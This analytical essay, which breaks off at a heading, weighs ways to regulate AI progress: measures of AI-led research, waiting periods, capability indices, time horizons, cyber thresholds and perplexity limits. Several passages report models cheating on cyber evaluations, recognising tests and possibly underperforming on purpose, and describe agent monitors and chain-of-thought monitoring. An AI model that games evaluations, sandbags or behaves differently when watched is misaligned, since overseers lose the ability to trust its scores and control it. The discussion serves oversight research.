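Anthropic has published the most detailed attempt to measure this. In September 2026, days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The Chinese news reports IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) and 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, give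 the values:

| Measure | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI research led by Claude | About 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| AI research in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% | August 2026 |
| AI research that Claude does fully autonomously | None | August 2026 |
| Agents working at the same time | About 30,000 | August 2026 |
| Agent decisions blocked before they took effect | About 0.002% of more than a billion | August 2026 |
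| Share of AI research compute spent on safety | About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 |
| The same share within AI-driven research | About 12% | 13–20 July 2026 |

IT之家 reports that to estimate the share of research that Claude leads, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the findings on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from high-level instructions and a person supervises.

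This is a reasonable way to follow a trend, and the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be explained by grading noise alone. It is a much weaker basis for a legal limit. Claude grades its own share of the work, and a company close to the limit could have staff approve a few more intermediate steps so that a task counts as collaboration. A limit on the share also would not limit the total amount of research. If people and AI both did twice as much, the share would stay the same while the company advanced faster.

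Companies also measure AI's share of research differently. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, which puts AI's share at 75%. A rule that AI may do no more than half of the research would put OpenAI over the limit and Anthropic under it, but OpenAI's figure measures how much work AI does, while Anthropic's measures how independently AI does it.

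Forbidding only full automation of AI research would not be enough either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objects that the company's argument overlooks how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. It also cites METR's own findings that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used.

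Human supervisors leave much of the oversight work to machines. An automated monitor blocks 0.002% of a billion decisions, or more than 20,000 actions in a month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. A regulator could require a minimum level of human review, but a limit based on the number of blocked actions would be hard to interpret, because that number falls both when agents behave better and when the monitor misses more.

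Compute allocation is probably the most practical of the three measures. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. A regulator could cap the compute a company uses for AI research while leaving it free to serve customers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers such a cap to blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

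A cap on research compute would need rules for what counts as research. A company that answers customers' questions and later trains on the answers could record the original compute as customer service. If the cap exempted safety research, the company would also have to separate that from other research. As models choose better experiments or need less compute to run, each FLOP of research compute yields more progress, so the cap would also have to fall over time.

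### The speed limits proposed by Amodei and Altman

Amodei (2026) wants to regulate when a company may use a new model for research, not how much research AI does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: a speed limit, risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and pacing in general.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. It runs from everyday uses of AI in engineering, which companies have had for years, to "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

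The proposed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially. This is a temporary cap on one use of a model, and it ends without the developer having to show that any safeguard works. It would become a gate if the agency required safety evidence before ending the wait.

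Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve model-weight security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

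Lifland estimated the effect of each measure with a computer model of AI progress. One milestone is an AI that can fully automate AI research, and a later one is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
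| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this somewhat underestimates the effect.

The longer wait gains only a few months because research continues in the meantime. Staff can keep using the previous model, so the company works with tools that are two or three months old. Even these estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could split one large advance into several small ones and argue that none qualifies.

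An inspector would also have to establish the purpose of the work. During Anthropic's 14-day period, staff may still use the new model for safety research, and some of the resulting tools may also improve capabilities. Another possible loophole is that post-training can continue for a long time, and a company could use the unfinished model before the period starts.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the car needs to stop. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and probably less, since research with older models would continue.

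Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. If Lifland is right, a delay of a few months would be useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

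On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman also said that AI companies would need common limits on how fast AI can improve itself, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). He described himself as a natural accelerationist who had come to this view with regret, and he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. His proposal with Brockman a week earlier had concerned how far AI may surpass people. His new position is closer to Amodei's and to the limit on yearly growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023.

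### Limits on how fast successive models may improve

A limit on yearly growth would restrict how much AI capabilities improve, regardless of how developers achieve the improvement. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits. A regulator could score each new model on a capability index that combines many tests, then compare the gain with a yearly allowance.

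Ho and colleagues give a rough sense of what different allowances would mean. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). An allowance of 0.3 units a year would therefore have roughly the same effect as freezing the size of training runs, and under a lower one developers would have to leave some efficiency gains unused.

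Scores for individual models are too imprecise to enforce a tight allowance. On Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scores 150.3, and GPT-5.2, released a month later, scores 152.0. But the uncertainty interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 157.0, so the true gain could have been almost seven points or zero.

A regulator could look for a change in the overall trend instead. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months when the scores were moderately noisy. But in simulations without acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation, so it would suit a trigger but not a cap.

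In real data, progress on the paper's scale sped up in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, so the alarm, which was set at a factor of 2, would not have gone off. Epoch AI also finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, but METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024. A legal limit on the rate of progress would have to specify which measure to use.

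The score also comes late, so a developer may already have used a model in research on the next one before a regulator finds that the model exceeds the allowance. A yearly allowance could encourage companies to save up progress. If unused allowance carried over, a company could release nothing for two years and then take a step twice as large, giving society less chance to adjust than two smaller steps would.

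## Limits set by tests of what a model can do

A limit on how capable a model may be, or on how much progress is allowed each year, requires a score for every new model. Tests can provide that score, but only once a model is at least partly trained. A regulator could combine many tests into one number, measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, or test for a single dangerous ability.

### One score from many tests

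A capability index such as Epoch AI's places models and tests on the same scale. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who had answered different questions. In the simplest version, a model's chance of success is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of its capability C minus the task's difficulty D:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. Ho and colleagues also give each test its own slope, because scores rise faster with capability on some tests than on others.

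Suppose three tests have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, and a new model scores 90%, 60% and 20% on them. Solving the formula for C gives a slightly different capability for each test:

| Test | Difficulty | Model's score | Capability implied by this test alone | Score predicted if C = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 90% | 2.2 | 92% |
| Medium | 2 | 60% | 2.4 | 60% |
| Hard | 4 | 20% | 2.6 | 17% |

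No single value fits all three scores exactly, so the analyst picks the one with the smallest overall error, here about 2.4. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance either, so the analyst estimates them together with the capabilities from the results of many models. The analyst doesn't need results from the same tests for every model, as long as the tests overlap enough.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A cap of 160 would therefore let a model lead GPT-5 by up to half as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cap would be precise, but a legislator couldn't tell from it what a model with 160 points could do.

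Uncertain scores make a tight yearly allowance hard to enforce, and they are a problem for a cap too. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in Epoch's data, 154.0, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Under a cap of 155, it would comply on the central estimate, but its true score might be over the limit.

An index can also hide a dangerous skill, because if only two of 40 tests concern hacking, a model could become much better at it with little change in its overall score. An index is better suited to tracking general progress. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR cautioned that the cause was uncertain.

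### How long a task a model can complete

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, which takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170, mostly in software, ranged from choosing which file probably contains a password, which takes seconds, to projects of about 30 hours.
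2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The first study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. Researchers fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, and find the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve is the item-response formula with human time in place of difficulty:

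P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ T)))

H is the model's horizon, T is the length of the task, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6, the model completes 86% of five-hour tasks but only 23% of 160-hour ones. It reaches 80% success on tasks of about eight hours, so a model with a horizon of a working week is fairly reliable only for about a day's work. This fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that horizons at 80% success are roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%.

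In early 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, and that length was doubling every seven months. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a cap of one working month (167 hours) in a little over seven months.

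The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that every variation of the method changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the estimates of how long people take on the tasks were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress each way, so the measure is better suited to limiting how fast capability grows than to setting a fixed cap on it.

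Increasing a model's time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which makes the problem smaller for today's models.

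### Thresholds for one dangerous ability

AI companies' safety frameworks set separate thresholds for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, because neither a general score nor a time horizon shows whether a model could cause a particular kind of harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Both levels allow work to proceed once the required safeguards are in place, whereas the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid systems with certain "precursor" traits outright.

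In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits. It must be able to do this without human help, for exploits of every severity, in many hardened (well-protected) real-world critical systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

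Neither condition includes a test score. This makes the threshold harder to game than a numerical one, but someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for certainty, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor Astra's chain of thought wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

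OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Because information about those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

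Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined several flaws into an attack that could run commands on a user's computer when they opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. So the rating was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found a large improvement, but with clear limits:

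| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These results are compatible with the Critical rating, because a model can break into many hardened systems even if it can't break into the hardest ones. But a company that read "many" more strictly could have cited the same figures to justify staying at High.

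The rating required OpenAI to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more attack requests, restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and extended automated monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI did not state a minimum acceptable refusal rate. It relies on other safeguards to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, and OpenAI itself judged that all these protections together were sufficient.

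OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's extra safety work to both the possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to tell how much delay the rating caused. OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

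The strongest outside evidence came on 1 December from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

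Progress had been fast. AISI reported that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore show what the models can do without restrictions, not what a customer could do with the public version. The fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50.

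The results are mainly relevant to the second condition for the Critical rating, an attack on a hardened target from start to finish, although a network with no active defenders is easier to attack than a well-run company's. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

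OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra on the basis of its own assessment. AISI published its results almost three months after the release, too late to affect that decision. Requiring evidence of this quality before release would have delayed the model until December.

### "Smarter than people"

Altman and Brockman's November proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Unlike OpenAI's thresholds for hacking, such a limit requires a comparison with people, which means choosing a group of people, choosing tasks, and combining the results.

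A model's measured time horizon can change by a factor of ten or more depending on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. If a model succeeds half the time on a task that takes a maintainer one hour, its horizon is one hour based on the maintainer's time and 5 to 18 hours based on the contractors'.

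The reference group could also include people who use AI. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as human abilities grow. If a regulator tested people working with the latest AI tools, each better model would raise human scores and so raise the limit for the next model. Testing people without AI would keep the limit more stable, but it would be a weaker measure of how well people could supervise the systems they work with.

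The choice of tasks matters because AI abilities are uneven. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm.

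Suppose a regulator measures a model's lead over experts in the units of the item-response formula. The model is 4 units ahead in mathematics and 2 ahead in coding, but 1 behind in choosing research questions and 1 behind in judging arguments. On a mathematics problem that an expert solves half the time, it succeeds 98% of the time. On an equally demanding research choice, it succeeds only 27% of the time. Whether it complies with a cap of 2 units above experts depends on how the regulator combines the four results:

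| Rule | Model's lead | Allowed under a cap of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all skills | +1 | Yes |
| Strongest skill | +4 | No |
| Weakest skill | −1 | Yes |

Averaging a model's scores across different skills makes little sense for safety, because a capable hacker is no less dangerous for being poor at philosophy. For misuse, the regulator should judge a model by its strongest dangerous skill. For the full automation of AI research, the weakest necessary skill matters more, because it limits the whole process unless people step in. A single limit on being "smarter than people" cannot serve both purposes. If it applied to a model's strongest skill, it could also forbid a harmless model that is useful in mathematics.

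Comparing models with people also becomes harder as models improve. A time horizon is based on how long people take to complete tasks, and METR estimates that time for tasks nobody has completed. Altman and Brockman prefer to measure text prediction, which needs no human timings but doesn't translate directly into abilities either.

### Why scores can be wrong

A test is saturated when the best models get almost everything right, after which it can no longer show how much better a new model is. This follows from the item-response formula, in which raising a score from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, but raising it from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7 units, almost 18 times as much. Near the top of the range, one badly written question in a hundred can affect scores more than a real difference between two models.

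Some tests are already too easy to measure the most capable models precisely. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested models without written reasoning, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less.

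METR has since added much longer tasks, but measurement is still becoming more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 attempts about one time in 20, so a perfect score makes a much lower rate unlikely. But it puts no upper bound on the model's ability, because a much stronger model would get the same score.

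When a new test replaces a saturated one, any legal limit based on the old test has to be converted to the new one. A regulator could not do this reliably unless it kept the old models accessible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when the organization revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some older models were no longer available.

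Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

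Under a cap, a developer has a reason to test its model badly, because a low score lets it continue. The rule would therefore have to specify the computing budget, the number of attempts and the tools, and require tests with safeguards off. Scores can also be too high, because a model that finds a shortcut may get credit for a skill it hasn't shown. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

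An accurate test score can soon be out of date. After testing Claude Mythos Preview in April, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a test on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. A limit based on a single test of each model would miss such gains, so developers would have to repeat the tests after any substantial change.

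Finally, a model may work out that it is being tested. In an experiment by AISI, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. This awareness weakens tests of behaviour most, because a model may follow rules during a test that it would break in ordinary use. A limit that is lifted when a model behaves safely in tests can therefore be lifted wrongly, even if the model's capability scores are accurate. A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, so a low score is weaker evidence of what it can do than a high one.

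## Limits set by how well a model predicts text

Altman and Brockman favour measuring AI capability by how well a pretrained model predicts text, which avoids several problems with capability tests. Testers don't have to write tasks or decide which tools the model may use. The measure also can't saturate as a test does, because no model can predict every word of a new text. But it leaves out everything a model learns in post-training, so critics think it is a poor basis for a limit.

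### How to calculate log-perplexity

To score a model, testers run it on a text it has not seen, record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text. Researchers also call this average the pretraining loss, or simply the loss. Suppose a short line of code has three tokens:

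| Token | Probability the model gave it | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.77 |

The log-perplexity is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a log-perplexity of 0. Confident mistakes raise the log-perplexity sharply, since a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6 to the sum.

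A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so text with a high probability takes up little space. A loss of 0.77 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token.

### Pachocki's case for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. He writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He therefore considers progress in compression key to understanding how AI advances. He wants developers to compare themselves by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it.

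Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A lower loss means a better model, so the limit would be a minimum. If the limit were 0.70, for example, a company could not train a model that scored 0.69 before reaching the milestone.

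Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured the figures on internal source code, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts them into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

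| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | The start of major mathematical results | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects | About 50% |

These small differences separate a fluent chatbot from a system that solves famous open problems, but equal steps on the scale are not equal steps in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction error to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) cites AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation for the range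 from 0.68 to 0.70 is thus an extrapolation from a few models, which matters for anyone choosing a threshold.

The measure has a clear advantage over training compute, because it also falls when a developer finds a better algorithm or better data. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called it a much better direction than compute alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. The outside estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos therefore looks too high, although McCandlish did not say that every model was below 10²⁶. A compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have affected the models below 10²⁶, whereas a limit on loss could have.

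Pachocki also points out that a chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity. Testers therefore can't change the score by giving the model more time to reason, which removes one of the main uncertainties in capability tests. But the score doesn't measure what the model can do when a customer lets it reason for hours.

### Why OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet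 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the figures as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped improving. He welcomed them as rare confirmation from a company that usually keeps such data secret. But a faster fall in loss is surprising even to people who expected progress to continue, because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. In these laws, one part of the loss is unavoidable and the rest shrinks by a constant proportion whenever compute grows tenfold. If the second part starts at 0.40 and shrinks by a tenth each time, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.040 and the next by only 0.036.

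One explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research. In that case the fall might continue or speed up. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. The loss figures alone can't settle whether this has already begun, because they don't show who or what found the improvements.

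LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human discoveries together, then used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime for a few larger training runs. The timing fits, because gw puts Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra five to six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw is not certain of this explanation but considers it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

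OpenAI's earlier results are consistent with a stall. As thezvi notes, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the rate since February. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the mathematical results of autumn 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. At that pace, the loss would take around 17 months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

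Anthropic's data suggest that a backlog at OpenAI is only part of the explanation. The prediction loss of Anthropic's models had kept falling before 2026, so the company had no comparable backlog to clear. Yet Techkoll reports that METR found this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

The curve could also be misleading because of how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a larger vocabulary, which produces fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the switch would have hidden some progress before 2026 and so exaggerated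 the later acceleration, but it could not have caused a fall that began two years afterward.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI describes its held-out dataset as small. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. The average loss would then have a standard error of 0.0015 over a million independent tokens and 0.015 over 10,000. An error of 0.015 is two thirds of a year's progress at the old rate, but only about an eighth of the fall on METR's line between February and November 2026. Random error of that size might distort the earlier trend, but it would not produce the recent drop.

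Another criticism is that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code without being better in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this in models whose parameters anyone can download. Their scores on code correlated strongly with their scores on web pages and other kinds of text.

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR changed trend when loss began to fall faster. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the underlying model's loss barely changes. If OpenAI relied more on such improvements before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards, a capability index could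 have risen at the same speed throughout. For example, pretraining might have contributed 2 points of a 15-point yearly gain at first and 10 later.

METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and the three researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. If they are right, a sudden fall in loss need not mean that AI as a whole is advancing faster. A limit on loss would also have done little to slow OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when most of its progress came from sources other than lower loss.

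### Kaplan's reply

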